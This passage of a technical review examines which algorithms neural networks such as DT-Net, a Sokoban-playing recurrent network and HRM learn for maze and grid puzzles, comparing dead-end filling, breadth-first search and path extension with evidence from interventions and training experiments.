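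In DT-Net, these changes in the hidden state do not alter the drawn route, because the state holds far more numbers than the mask has pixels and many different states produce the same mask. For example, if two numbers in the state alternate between (3, 1) and (1, 3) and the output head uses only their sum, it receives 4 every time. The scores can also change slightly without changing the mask. A pixel whose score difference alternates between +5 and +7 stays white.

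Training does not penalize changes in the network's state, because both loss terms score only the output. Progressive loss does discourage state alternation that changes the output mask, because some of the runs it scores end at odd iterations. Without it, a network could in principle produce a correct mask only after even numbers of iterations.

Knutson and colleagues found no relation between accuracy and the hidden state's long-run behavior. DT-Net solved every maze in their size tests despite its cycles, while PI-Net settled on every 69×69 maze but did not solve them all. Settling is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct answer. But DT-Net had no failures in these tests to compare with its successes, and Knutson and colleagues did not report how its hidden state behaves on mazes with loops or with several exits at the start, where it does fail.

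The cycles can prevent the network from stopping automatically. A common rule stops the iteration when the residual falls below a small tolerance. In a two-point cycle, the residual always equals the distance between the two points, so a rule with a smaller tolerance never stops the network, even if the mask has been correct for thousands of iterations. Comparing each state with the one two iterations earlier would detect two-point cycles but could miss two-loop ones. Bansal and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing a large number of iterations in advance. This is safe because extra iterations do no harm, but it wastes computation on easy mazes.

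Another remedy is to build a block that cannot alternate between states. Bear, Prügel-Bennett and Hare (2024), in *Rethinking Deep Thinking*, limit the weights of the repeated block so that it brings any two states closer together. Such a block, called a contraction, has exactly one fixed point and approaches it from every starting state. It cannot alternate between two states $p$ and $q$, because swapping them would leave the distance between them unchanged. So if DT-Net's two-point cycles are genuine, its block is not a contraction.

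However, a contraction also shrinks the traces of useful information. If each iteration multiplied differences by 0.9, a difference would fall below a hundred-thousandth of its original size within 110 iterations, but a signal in a large maze may have to travel for hundreds of iterations. Bear and colleagues therefore keep the factor just below 1.

Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, leave the block free to oscillate and change how they apply it. Their network is a transformer that repeats its layers, and they tested it on mazes and other puzzles. For some inputs its state kept circling within a small region. Their solution, damping, moves only part of the way to each new state:

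$$z_{\text{new}} = \eta f(z) + (1-\eta)z, \qquad 0<\eta<1.$$

In the example with $1-z$, setting $\eta$ to one half turns 0.2 into 0.5 in one step. Damping does not move the fixed points, because if $f(z)=z$ then the average of $z$ and $f(z)$ is also $z$. Movahedi and colleagues reduce $\eta$ whenever the residual stops improving and stop the network once the residual is small enough. Applying the same procedure to DT-Net would require no retraining and would show whether there is a fixed point between its two alternating states and whether that point gives the same route.

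## Why did training produce this algorithm, and do mazes with loops change it?

The training mazes alone can't explain why DT-Net came to resemble dead-end filling. In an acyclic maze, the shortest route, the only route and the cells left after removing the dead ends are all the same, so the 50,000 training masks are equally consistent with a network that finds any of the three. The explanation must lie in the architecture, the loss or the way training improves a network step by step. Researchers have suggested that training favoured a fast algorithm or a simple one. To judge either suggestion, we need to compare dead-end filling with a rival algorithm such as breadth-first search, the natural choice, which finds a shortest route in any maze, even one with loops.

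### Breadth-first search as a repeated local rule

Breadth-first search spreads from the start in a wave, labelling the start 0, its open neighbours 1, their unlabelled open neighbours 2, and so on until it reaches the goal. It then traces a path back from the goal, moving each time to a neighbour whose label is one lower, until it reaches the start. Chip designers use the grid version to route wires and call it the Lee algorithm, after a 1961 paper by C. Y. Lee.

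Here is a small maze with one side branch:

```
  s --- a --- b --- c --- t
              |
              x
              |
              y
```

| Round | Dead-end filling | Breadth-first search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | y closes | a gets label 1 |
| 2 | x closes, finished | b gets label 2 |
| 3 | no change | c and x get label 3 |
| 4 | no change | t and y get label 4 |
| 5 | no change | the trace marks c |
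| 6 | no change | the trace marks b |
| 7 | no change | the trace marks a |
| 8 | no change | the trace reaches s, finished |

On a route of $L$ steps, the search takes $2L$ rounds. Filling takes as many rounds as the deepest side branch has cells, so the search would be faster in a maze with a short route and a very long dead end. Kim and No place the start and goal of their mazes as far apart as possible, which limits the depth of side branches. A branch that leaves the route $i$ steps from the nearer endpoint can be at most $i$ cells deep, because otherwise its tip would be more than $L$ steps from the other endpoint. No branch is therefore deeper than $L/2$, and filling needs at most a quarter of the search's rounds.

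DT-Net's training budget of 30 iterations doesn't rule out breadth-first search. Information can travel about 75 cells in that time. A search from one end sends a wave along the route and then traces it back, so it would run out of time on routes of more than about 37 steps. The longest conceivable route in a 9×9 maze has 48 steps, which would require 96 cells of travel. A search from both ends would have enough time, because the two waves meet in the middle and the trace then runs outward in both directions. This takes about $L$ rounds for a route of $L$ steps, or 20 iterations for the longest route.

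Memory doesn't rule out the search either. Plain filling stores one bit per cell, open or filled. The search can use labels that repeat 0, 1, 2 instead of storing full distances, which grow with the maze. Neighbouring cells on a grid differ by one in their distance from the start, so a cell labelled 0 was reached from a neighbour labelled 2, and its other neighbours are labelled 1. Each cell needs three labels, a blank value and a mark for the trace, which is very little for a network with 128 numbers per pixel.

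Breadth-first search is still more work to build. In *Pathfinding Neural Cellular Automata*, Earle, Togelius and colleagues (2023) wrote it by hand into the weights of a network that applies one convolutional layer repeatedly. The network uses eight main channels. Two record whether the wave from each endpoint has reached the cell, one counts how long ago a wave first arrived, four check the neighbours in each direction while the route is traced, and one holds the finished route. A cell joins the route if a neighbour is already on it and the cell's own count is exactly one higher than that neighbour's. If there are several shortest routes, the network marks them all.

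DT-Net's late hidden states mostly alternate between two points, so it can't contain a counter that rises forever like this one. It could still contain a search that stores its labels differently.

The comparison above is also too favourable to dead-end filling. DT-Net recovers after researchers replace its state with one from another maze, which plain one-bit erasure could not do. The version of filling that can recover needs a separate mark for each neighbour, so up to four per cell. Breadth-first search also has a version that recovers, in which every cell except the start keeps resetting its distance to one more than the lowest distance among its neighbours. If the farthest cell is n steps from the start, this corrects any wrong distances within n rounds, and the trace can then correct itself in the same way.

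Some further evidence suggests that DT-Net does more than one-bit erasure. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) froze each pixel's hidden state in the released DT-Net at the iteration when its answer last changed. Under plain erasure this should be harmless, since a cell needs no further updates once its answer is final. The frozen network solved none of the 32 mazes of size 9×9. But the output head also reads neighbouring pixels, so a frozen pixel's answer can still change. About 2.9% of frozen pixels changed their answer, some 17 per image, and a single wrong pixel makes a maze count as unsolved.

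The main advantages of filling are that it has only one phase and needs only a sum and a threshold. The search has to compare labels and run a trace that can't begin until the wave has arrived.

### Did training favour a fast algorithm?

When he published his plots, Garriga-Alonso suggested that training favors algorithms that need few iterations. Training scores the network after a random number of iterations, so the network does best if it has a workable answer as early as possible. Dead-end filling is quick on many mazes because it works on all the branches at once.

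The pressure he describes comes from progressive loss, which had a weight of only 1% in Bansal and colleagues' best maze setting. The rest of the loss doesn't reward finishing sooner. Progressive loss can speed up a network when the loss is weighted more heavily. On 512-bit parity strings, where its weight was 100%, accuracy peaked after 237 iterations instead of 466. On 59×59 mazes, accuracy peaked after 984 iterations instead of 999.

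The released DT-Net seems to solve mazes more slowly than dead-end filling requires. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* tested it on 32 mazes of size 9×9. The average pixel had its final answer after 6.2 iterations, but the network had solved all 32 mazes only from iteration 25 onward, so it used most of the 30 iterations that training allowed. At two rounds per iteration, dead-end filling would need at most 24 iterations for the longest possible dead end in such a maze, and ordinary dead ends are much shorter.

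The loss with which Bansal and colleagues penalized long run times is a more direct test. In general form, such a loss is

$$L=\sum_{k=1}^{m} w_k\,\ell_k,\qquad w_1<w_2<\dots<w_m,$$

where $\ell_k$ is the ordinary loss of the mask after iteration $k$. A network that finds the right mask at iteration 15 pays for the first 14 masks and almost nothing afterwards. One that needs 25 iterations also pays for ten more masks, and those have larger weights. If pressure for speed is what leads to a scalable algorithm, this loss should have helped.

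It did the opposite. The resulting networks solved 93.8% of the 33×33 mazes but none of the 59×59 ones. On 512-bit parity strings, accuracy was 72%, compared with 97% for progressive loss. Something must have broken down at longer distances or after more iterations, because an accumulation of small errors doesn't explain the failure on large mazes. A 59×59 maze has 3.1 times as many open cells as a 33×33 maze, so if each cell carried its own small risk of error, accuracy should have fallen only to about $0.938^{3.1}$, or 82%.

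Esteves and colleagues varied the weight of progressive loss itself, using mazes drawn with one pixel per cell instead of four. They trained the network of Bansal and colleagues on 9×9 mazes and tested it on 59×59 mazes, with these results (mean and standard deviation):

| Weight of progressive loss | Accuracy on 59×59 thin mazes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 47% ± 37 |
| 0.01 | 43% ± 38 |
| 0.1 | 22% ± 28 |
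| 0.5 | 0.2% ± 0.2 |
| 1 | 5% ± 6 |

The differences among the first three rows could be due to chance, but the collapse at 0.5 and above could not. Progressive loss rewards early answers, but it also makes the network continue from half-finished states, so the reward for early answers may not have caused the collapse. Still, in both experiments, networks extrapolated worse when training pushed harder for early answers.

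Neither experiment fully tested Garriga-Alonso's explanation, because neither team checked which algorithm the networks had learned. The networks trained under pressure to finish quickly might have learned dead-end filling with a fault that appears only in long runs. Mild pressure might also favour filling even if strong pressure disrupts it. A better test would vary which algorithm is faster. Researchers could train one network on acyclic mazes with distant endpoints, where filling is much faster, and another on acyclic mazes with short routes and very long dead ends, where the search is faster. If training favours the faster algorithm, the second network should solve its mazes in fewer steps than filling the long dead ends would take. Both algorithms would produce the same final masks, so the researchers would have to compare intermediate outputs or test both networks on mazes with loops.

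### Did it favour a simple one?

Knutson and colleagues end their paper with a different suggestion, posed as a question, that these networks may learn the simplest algorithm that fits the training data. This depends on what counts as simple. Dead-end filling is very compact for a convolutional network, since one convolution and two ReLU operations can carry out a full round, though a person may find it simpler to follow the corridors from start to goal than to erase everything else.

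Earle and colleagues build on a theory from Keyulu Xu and others, who argued that a network needs fewer examples to learn an algorithm if the network's parts correspond to the algorithm's steps. A network that repeats one block only has to learn the step inside the loop. This favours any algorithm that repeats a local rule, including breadth-first search, their example, so it doesn't explain why a network would learn dead-end filling instead.

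The networks that Earle and colleagues trained are more informative. The training set was 10,000 random 16×16 grids with scattered walls, which often have several routes, and the network has to find the shortest. The best designs completed about 97% of new grids, apparently without using the hand-written search. In the example shown, the network first activated all the open cells, then strengthened those between the endpoints and gradually faded the rest. This can't have been plain dead-end filling, which would have kept the loops. But it suggests that such networks easily learn to start with every open cell and remove the wrong ones, even when the training data don't specifically reward removing dead ends.

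The failures at the start cell are harder to explain if training produces the simplest algorithm that fits the data. The simplest way to protect the endpoints is to always keep them open, and that rule would have solved every acyclic maze. But DT-Net failed on more than a quarter of the 9×9 mazes in which the start could have several exits.

When Bear and colleagues trained their own variant of the architecture on 9×9 mazes, it often learned trivial solutions that did not work on larger mazes, so they switched to training on 17×17 mazes. The small mazes evidently allow solutions other than a general algorithm, and some networks find those more easily. At most, then, training favours whatever is simple for a particular architecture under a particular training method. This is difficult to test without a way to measure that simplicity before seeing what the network learns.

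Training may also favor dead-end filling because a network can learn it in small steps, although none of these experiments tests this. The loss scores every pixel separately, so each step can lower it. In the small maze above, a mask that shows all the open cells has two wrong cells. A network that learns to erase the tip of a branch has one wrong cell, and if it then learns to repeat the step, it has none. A network learning breadth-first search would not improve gradually like this, because a wave that reaches every open cell doesn't identify the route until the network also learns to trace it back. Researchers could check this explanation by saving copies of a network throughout training. If it is right, the early copies should erase only the tips of dead ends, and later copies should erase longer and longer branches.

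### Retraining on mazes with loops

If the acyclic mazes left the choice of algorithm open, adding loops should help settle it, because dead-end filling no longer gives the right answer. Suppose the small maze had a detour from a to c through three extra cells, e, f and g. Dead-end filling would keep the detour. Breadth-first search would leave it out, because the wave would reach c through b in round 3, when the other branch had only reached f, and the trace would go back through b.

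Knutson and colleagues trained three kinds of network from scratch:

- DT-Net, with progressive loss at the usual weight of 0.01.
- IT-Net, a fixed-point network that they built because the original PI-Net code was difficult to adapt for training. It has 1.37 million weights, compared with DT-Net's 0.78 million, and stops when its state has nearly settled or after 100 iterations. Training uses a shortcut that computes the gradient from the last application of the block only.
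- FF-Net, an ordinary feed-forward network with 30 layers and 8.89 million weights.

They trained each kind at percolations of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99. Every training set had 100,000 mazes of size 9×9, with a tenth held back for validation. The tests covered a range of maze sizes and percolations, with 1,000 mazes for each combination.

Average accuracy over all the test mazes jumped when training percolation rose from 0 to 0.01, especially for DT-Net. At 0.01, only about 15% of the training mazes have a loop. Knutson and colleagues found the size of the jump surprising and suggested that DT-Net may have switched to a different class of algorithm, one that can handle loops.

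The jump is less surprising given how many training mazes dead-end filling would fail to solve. Exact filling fails on every maze with a loop, so it would fail on about 1,400 training mazes at a percolation of 0.001 but more than 13,000 at 0.01. The average also exaggerates the change, because most of the tested combinations of size and percolation consist largely of looped mazes. A filling network scores nearly zero on those, so even a modest ability to handle loops would raise the average a lot.

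The networks trained with loops also became worse at solving mazes larger than 9×9 as training percolation rose, while the DT-Net trained without loops solved the larger acyclic mazes perfectly. Knutson and colleagues looked for a pattern in the sizes and percolations that the retrained networks could handle, and found only that accuracy fell as the test mazes became less like the training mazes. The retrained networks' masks were also less consistent than those of the original DT-Net, and the researchers could not match them to any known algorithm.

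One likely reason for the poorer extrapolation is that loops make routes shorter. Opening a wall can shorten the shortest route but never lengthen it. In an acyclic 9×9 maze, a route can have up to 48 steps. If all the walls between rooms are open, no shortest route has more than 16, which a signal can cover in seven iterations. Training on very open mazes therefore gives a network little practice in carrying information over long distances, which large mazes require.

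Ties between shortest routes are another possible problem. Four connected rooms in a square offer two equally short routes between opposite corners, but the training mask shows only one. If nothing in the image indicates which one, the network can do no better than give each a probability of about 50%, and the predicted mask may then contain both routes or neither. A fully open 5×5 grid of rooms has 70 shortest routes between opposite corners. The test counts any of them as correct, but the training loss penalizes all except the one in the training mask.

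A percolation of 0.99 also provides little variety. In 85% of such mazes, every wall between rooms is open, so they differ only in the positions of the endpoints. With 25 rooms, that allows at most 600 distinct images. If the generator also required the start to be a dead end, it would have had to discard these mazes.

More varied data don't always harm extrapolation. During training, Earle and colleagues repeatedly altered some of their grids at random and kept those on which the network did worst. For their 128-channel network, accuracy on 32×32 grids rose from 90 to 97, on a scale where an empty mask scores 0 and a perfect one 100. But the average route in the training grids also grew, from 9 cells to about 24, whereas percolation shortens routes. To separate the effect of loops from that of route length, someone could retrain DT-Net on looped mazes with the same route lengths as the acyclic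 ones.

### IT-Net's different answer

The retrained IT-Net whose training mazes had no loops solved mazes with loops better than the DT-Net and FF-Net that were also trained without loops. Knutson and colleagues show two looped mazes in which an IT-Net drew a single valid route, while DT-Net kept the loops. IT-Net's route was as short as the stored solution in one maze and longer than necessary in the other. They don't give the training percolation for the IT-Net in these examples, so it may not be the one trained without loops.

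An IT-Net that keeps only the longer side of a loop has learned something closer to "find a route" than to dead-end filling or breadth-first search. Dead-end filling would have kept both sides, and breadth-first search would not have chosen the longer one. Acyclic mazes are also consistent with this interpretation, because they have only one route that doesn't double back.

IT-Net also trained on loop-free mazes but performed better than DT-Net on mazes with loops, which is evidence that the training mazes did not force DT-Net to keep loops. The two networks differ in their number of weights, their loss and how their gradients are computed, so we can't tell which difference was responsible. The result may also be due to variation between training runs, because each result in the study comes from a single trained network. Knutson and colleagues also tried many training settings and kept the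 best-performing networks as representatives, so the 18 networks are not a random sample.

### How much depends on the training run?

Every training run starts from random weights, which are set by the random seed. Esteves and colleagues tested the network of Bansal and colleagues, trained with progressive loss, on 59×59 mazes. Across ten seeds, it averaged 91%, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points.

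The ten runs together fell 89 points short of perfect accuracy. Nearly all of that shortfall must come from one run for the standard deviation to be as large as 27 points. That run scored 15% at most, and the other nine together lost fewer than four points. So nine runs extrapolated almost perfectly and one failed almost completely. Without progressive loss, the average was 87% and the standard deviation was 28 points, so at least one run scored about 33% at most.

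Bansal and colleagues left out of their averages any run that had not fitted the training mazes, and the failed run may have been such a run. Their average of 97%, with a much smaller spread, would then describe only successful runs. Chance differences between training runs can matter far more, as they did on the thin mazes. With little or no progressive loss, the standard deviation on these mazes was nearly as large as the average, although they had the same layout and were only drawn differently.

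Training other networks of this type also gives inconsistent results. Bear and colleagues trained 30 copies of a narrow version of the DT-Net design on the parity task, and only two exceeded 90% on 512-bit strings. In one setting tested by Earle and colleagues, the average and spread over five runs suggest that two runs learned the maze task and three learned nothing.

These figures all measure accuracy. How often a successful run learns dead-end filling is much less clear, because different algorithms can solve the same acyclic mazes. The evidence for filling in networks of roughly this design comes from the released DT-Net, the network Garriga-Alonso trained, and a brief remark about "back-filling" in *understanding mesa optimization using toy models*, an AI Safety Camp project plan. Even if these were three separate networks picked at random, and all three really fill dead ends, the true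 share could be fairly low. If only 37% of successful runs learned the algorithm, three randomly picked runs would all have learned it about one time in twenty.

Researchers could measure the share with existing methods. They could train a few dozen copies of DT-Net on the original mazes, keep those that solve 59×59 mazes, and compare each with the dead-end filling program on mazes that have both loops and dead ends. Training one copy took Bansal and colleagues up to eight hours on a single graphics card from 2018.

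## What algorithms have been found in other networks that solve mazes and grid puzzles?

The most detailed account of an algorithm inside a recurrent convolutional network comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto target squares on a grid. The Sokoban research began with Garriga-Alonso's maze experiment, as he notes in *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends*. The Sokoban network builds routes square by square, whereas DT-Net mostly erases squares that aren't part of a route. The evidence for the Sokoban algorithm is also stronger than for DT-Net's, because researchers have traced much of it to particular channels and weights.

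### The Sokoban network

The network has three convolutional LSTM layers, the kind of gated layer that NeuralSolver uses, and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, which are grids of numbers with one number per square. The hidden state carries over from one move to the next. The layers also receive the current image again on every pass, much as in DT-Net.

DT-Net's training data included the finished route for every maze, but the Sokoban network learned by reinforcement learning, without any solutions or any description of what a push does. It played levels, and training adjusted its weights to increase its reward. It earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box placed on a target, and lost 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every move. The 900,000 training levels were 10×10 grids with four boxes each.

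Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found signs that this network plans ahead. It solved 4.7% more levels when it ran for six extra steps before its first move. It also sometimes walked in a circle near the start of a level, which costs points without changing the board. When the researchers replaced each circle with the same number of idle steps, the network then made the same moves for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60% of cases, so the circles seem to serve mainly as extra computing time. Linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to the hidden state, predicted where the boxes would go, and editing the state along the probes' directions changed the network's moves. This showed that the hidden state contains a plan, but did not explain how the network forms it.

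### Path channels

In their later paper, from ICLR 2026, Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels individually and classed 59 as path channels, most of which stand for a direction of movement. If the "box right" channel is active on a square, a box that reaches that square will be pushed right. A plan to move a box two squares down and then two squares right appears as activity in a "down" channel on two squares and in a "right" channel on the next two.

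Two boxes may need to cross the same square in different directions at different times. The network handles this by storing roughly the next ten moves in short-term channels and those about 10 to 50 steps ahead in long-term channels. It keeps the later push in a long-term channel until the first box has passed, then transfers it to a short-term one.

To test these labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what a group of channels had stored from the previous step. The channels could still recompute their values from the current image and the rest of the network, so only their memory was lost. Erasing the memory of the 59 path channels lowered the share of solved levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels explains only part of the gap.

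They also tried to redirect the network by editing the channels according to their labels. Across 10,000 moves, edits to the box channels produced the chosen alternative move 86.3% of the time, and edits to the channels for the player's path did so 53.2% of the time. The second figure is lower partly because those channels matter only when the player is not pushing a box. The linear probes from earlier work scored 82.5% and 20.7% on the same tasks. Those probes had mixed the path channels with others that merely correlated with the plan.

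### How a plan grows

Some of the network's weights respond to boxes and targets in the image and mark the first few squares of a possible route. Other weights, called plan extension kernels, then lengthen the route. A box pushed right lands on the next square, where the player can push it right again, so one kernel copies activity in the "right" channel one square to the right, which extends the route forward from the box. Another kernel copies that activity one square to the left, which extends the route backward from the target.

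Suppose a box stands on square 1 of a corridor and its target is square 7, so the box needs a push to the right from each of squares 1 to 6. If each kernel moves the plan by one square per step, the two ends meet quickly:

| Step | Plan from the box | Plan from the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 1 | 1, 2 | 5, 6 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 (joined) |

Turns use separate kernels, which copy activity from one direction's channel to another's. Their weights are smaller, so a plan tends to continue straight until something blocks it. Leaving out the gates and the long-term channels, the update for the "right" channel at square $v$ is roughly

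$$R_v^{\text{new}} = g\big(a\,(R_{v-1}+R_{v+1}) + b\,T_v - c\,(L_v+U_v+D_v) + e_v\big), \qquad a>b>0,\quad c>0.$$

Here $v-1$ and $v+1$ are the squares to the left and right, and $L$, $U$ and $D$ are the channels for the other directions. $T_v$ collects the activity arriving through turns, and $g$ is an increasing function. The term $e_v$ comes from the objects in the level. It is positive where a plan should begin and negative at walls and other places where a plan must stop.

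The negative values also let the network abandon a bad route. Extension kernels copy negative values as well as positive ones, so when a plan runs into a wall, the negative value spreads back along the plan and weakens it. In one 20×20 level, the plan growing backward from the target reached a fork, went straight on and ended at a wall. Negative values then spread back toward the fork, the other branch became active, and the plan reached the box. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the plan continued through the wall.

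They repeated this intervention across 512 levels, when part of a plan had suddenly lost more than half its strength next to a negative square. Making the negative square positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels but only 48.9% for the short-term ones. Backtracking therefore explains most of the sudden losses in distant plans. In the short-term channels, negative values also arise when plans compete.

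This competition is the $-c$ term in the formula. Each direction suppresses the others on the same square, so a small lead grows until only one direction remains active. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes. One went down and then right, and the other went right and then down. Both were active at first, but within two steps one had suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the weights connecting the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

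The network usually chooses the shorter of two routes because the shorter route's two ends normally meet first. It doesn't compare the routes' lengths. In one test, the researchers started the network with two nearly complete plans, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing its last two squares. The network chose the longer one. When the longer plan was missing three squares instead of two, the network chose the shorter one.

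### Building routes and erasing dead ends

Dead-end filling starts with every corridor open and removes cells, while the Sokoban network starts with a few marked squares and adds more. Erasing dead ends would help little in Sokoban because an open room may have none, and the remaining squares would not show which way to push the boxes.

The Sokoban network's backtracking resembles dead-end filling, especially the negative paint that Garriga-Alonso described, because in both a negative mark spreads back from a blocked end. But dead-end filling removes every dead-end branch in the maze, while the network removes only branches that a plan has already entered.

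The two procedures would also treat a loop differently, where two routes join the same endpoints. Dead-end filling keeps both routes because it has no mechanism for one to suppress the other. The Sokoban network has such a mechanism, which is a simple addition to a local rule. A convolutional network can therefore learn to choose between routes without counting distances, though it may not choose the shortest.

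DT-Net handles large grids better than the Sokoban network. Its accuracy on acyclic mazes did not fall even at 99×99, while a plan in the Sokoban network weakens with each square added to it. The original Sokoban network solved a winding test level only up to 15×15, and to run it on larger grids, the researchers had to replace its final layers, which accept only one grid size. Multiplying the weights that maintain the hidden state by 1.2 extended the limit to 25×25, but multiplying them by 1.4 could make the plan get stuck in a loop while other activity changed chaotically. This experiment is useful evidence for the extension kernels because the researchers predicted from the mechanism which weights to strengthen, and strengthening all the weights or only the path channels' kernels did not work as well.

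Taufeeque and colleagues found similar path channels and extension kernels in four more networks trained from different random weights. In most of these networks, they also found that directions compete by suppressing each other. In saved copies of the main network, they found this mutual suppression after 19 million of the 2 billion training steps, so it developed very early and most of the training refined it.

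Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels, and they can't explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another. Moving the player one square sometimes changes the network's plan for no apparent reason.

### Giving a model the dead-end order

Kim and No trained masked diffusion models with 1.3 million weights to restore hidden labels in 10,000 acyclic mazes of 10×10 rooms each. This task comes closer to dead-end filling, but what the models do by themselves does not.

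The models normally start with the labels they are most confident about. This order can't be the same as in dead-end filling, because switching to the dead-end order changed their accuracy even though the weights and the method of predicting each label stayed the same. In mazes with very long corridors, their errors usually came in long stretches. In 80% of the failures that Kim and No analysed, the wrong cells formed one continuous path. The model with standard training most often added a false branch, while the two trained to favour confident guesses nearly always deleted part of the true route.

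Checking the finished answer fixed almost none of these errors. Kim and No hid one label at a time and had the model predict it again, but with corridors of at least 60 cells, accuracy rose only from 67.5% to 68.5% in one model and did not change in the other two. A label in the middle of a stretch of wrong labels has wrong labels on both sides, which lead the model to repeat the mistake.

The dead-end order avoids this, because when the model reaches a cell on a side branch, the neighbours already determine its label. The models' high accuracy in this order suggests that they learned this local inference in training, but Kim and No supplied the order. Dead-end filling needs both the inference and the order. A recurrent network doesn't need to be given the order, because every cell can apply the same rule at every iteration and will change only when its neighbours' states meet the rule's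 condition.

For the model with standard training, the dead-end order helped only in the groups with corridors of at least 50 cells, which are rare in ordinary mazes. In a similar experiment on Sudoku, the imposed order did not help. Kim and No took that order from a program that first fills cells that have only one possible digit and guesses when none remain. The standard model filled 57.8% of the blank cells correctly in this order, compared with 62.9% in its own order. Finding a dead end also determines its label, but choosing which Sudoku cell to guess does not determine its digit.

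### Recursive reasoning models

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a transformer with 27 million weights that repeatedly updates two hidden states. It updates the low-level state several times for each update of the high-level state, and it reads the answer from the high-level state. In a transformer, every cell can receive information from every other cell in a single layer, so HRM doesn't have DT-Net's limit of two and a half cells per iteration. Like DT-Net, HRM is trained on finished answers.

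*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), the paper that introduced the network, shows the network's unfinished answers on mazes. Several possible paths seem to appear at first, and then the blocked or inefficient ones disappear. This sounds like the pictures of the 2021 maze networks and is just as ambiguous. The paper doesn't definitively identify the algorithm.

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) later found that HRM's solutions to 30×30 mazes largely stabilize after the first of its 16 steps, each of which contains several updates. Rodrigues and Kang also replaced one of the hidden states with a state from a different maze. From step 4 onward, replacing the low-level state lowered the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points, while replacing the high-level state had little effect until the last step. The low-level state therefore seems to carry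 the route between steps. HRM apparently can't reliably recover from this kind of swap, although it receives the maze again at every low-level update. By contrast, DT-Net recovered from a similar swap almost every time.

Rodrigues and Kang also looked for something like the path channels but did not find it. Linear probes could predict properties such as path validity with about 90% accuracy, but removing the directions the probes used did no more damage than removing random ones. They also used sparse autoencoders to decompose the hidden states into thousands of simpler features. Removing the 50 features ranked most important did no more damage than removing 50 random ones. The route information may be spread across the state, or these tools may be unsuited to finding it.

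Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, measured how far the information travels. They added noise to the hidden state at one cell and recorded where the state changed as a result. In HRM's high-level state, 37% of the change stayed within one cell along the path, compared with 2.6% expected by chance. In the Tiny Recursive Model, a related network that uses one module for both kinds of update, the figure was 58%. The updates are mostly local even though the architecture doesn't require it, and repeating them can spread their effects further. This would suit dead-end filling, breadth-first search and path extension equally well.

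Researchers disagree about how HRM works on Sudoku. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, followed individual puzzles and found that the error often stayed flat for many steps and then fell abruptly to zero. On other puzzles, the network got stuck on a wrong answer. They call this "guessing", meaning that the network jumps from one stable state to another until it happens to reach the right one. *Recursive Reasoning as Attractor Landscape Search* describes the Tiny Recursive Model in similar terms. Rodrigues and Kang, however, describe HRM as gradually refining its answer.

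The disagreement may come from averaging. If the error drops suddenly on each puzzle but at different steps, the average error falls smoothly. Ren and Liu found this difference between their average and individual curves. Rodrigues and Kang's evidence for gradual refinement comes mainly from averages, so it doesn't rule out sudden drops on individual puzzles.

Dead-end filling never has to jump in this way, because every cell it removes is certainly off the route. Safe deductions like this can't always solve hard Sudoku puzzles, so a network trained on these puzzles needs a way to try an answer and recover if it is wrong. Ren and Liu found that HRM often lacks this ability. It could even fail on a puzzle with one blank cell, but adding easier puzzles to the training data fixed this.

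### When the visible steps mislead

DT-Net's unfinished masks are useful evidence because training does little to constrain them. *TACIT* (Medeiros, 2026) describes a transformer that solves acyclic mazes, but its intermediate images are much less informative. They show almost no route for the first 68% of the process, then the entire route appears within the next 2%. Medeiros takes this as evidence that the model doesn't build the route step by step, and compares it to sudden human insight.

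The training method gives a simpler explanation. The network learns to turn the unsolved image $x_0$ into the solved image $x_1$ along a straight blend:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1.$$

As a pixel on the route goes from white to red, its red value stays at 1 while its green and blue values fall as $1-t$. This happens at the same rate everywhere on the route, so all of these pixels cross any fixed threshold for red at once. To follow this blend, the network also has to compute the whole route at the beginning, because the required change, $x_1-x_0$, is the same at every moment. Whatever search it performs must therefore happen mostly within the first pass, and the later images only show the route fading in.

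*From Pixels to BFS* (2026) reports that all the multimodal large language models it tested, which accept images as well as text, first copied the maze into a grid of characters and then tried paths one at a time, backing up whenever they hit a wall. The paper compares this to breadth-first search, but trying one path and backing up is closer to depth-first search. The evidence is the models' written output, which may leave out some of the computation that produced it.

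### How the cases compare

| Network | Training signal | Procedure recovered | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DT-Net | Finished routes | Erases dead ends, with an unreliable exception at the start | Final masks compared with a program, and a few sets of intermediate outputs |
| Sokoban network | Rewards from play | Extends plans from boxes and targets, prunes blocked ones and lets the rest compete | Channels, weights and interventions |
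| Masked diffusion models | Hidden labels to restore | A local inference that works well in dead-end order, but not the order itself | The same weights tested with two orders |
| HRM on mazes | Finished routes | Most of the route forms in the first step, by an unknown method | Intermediate outputs and swapped states |
| HRM on Sudoku | Finished grids | Jumps between stable states, some of them wrong | Error and hidden states followed through individual puzzles |

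Training on finished routes doesn't by itself lead to dead-end filling. DT-Net, HRM and the masked diffusion models all learned from correct labels for every cell, but only DT-Net has been matched to that algorithm. The architecture probably matters too. In the two convolutional networks, information has to spread from neighbour to neighbour, which suits a procedure that changes a few cells at a time. A transformer can combine distant parts of the grid in one layer. The networks also differ in their puzzles and training methods, so the comparison can't separate the causes.

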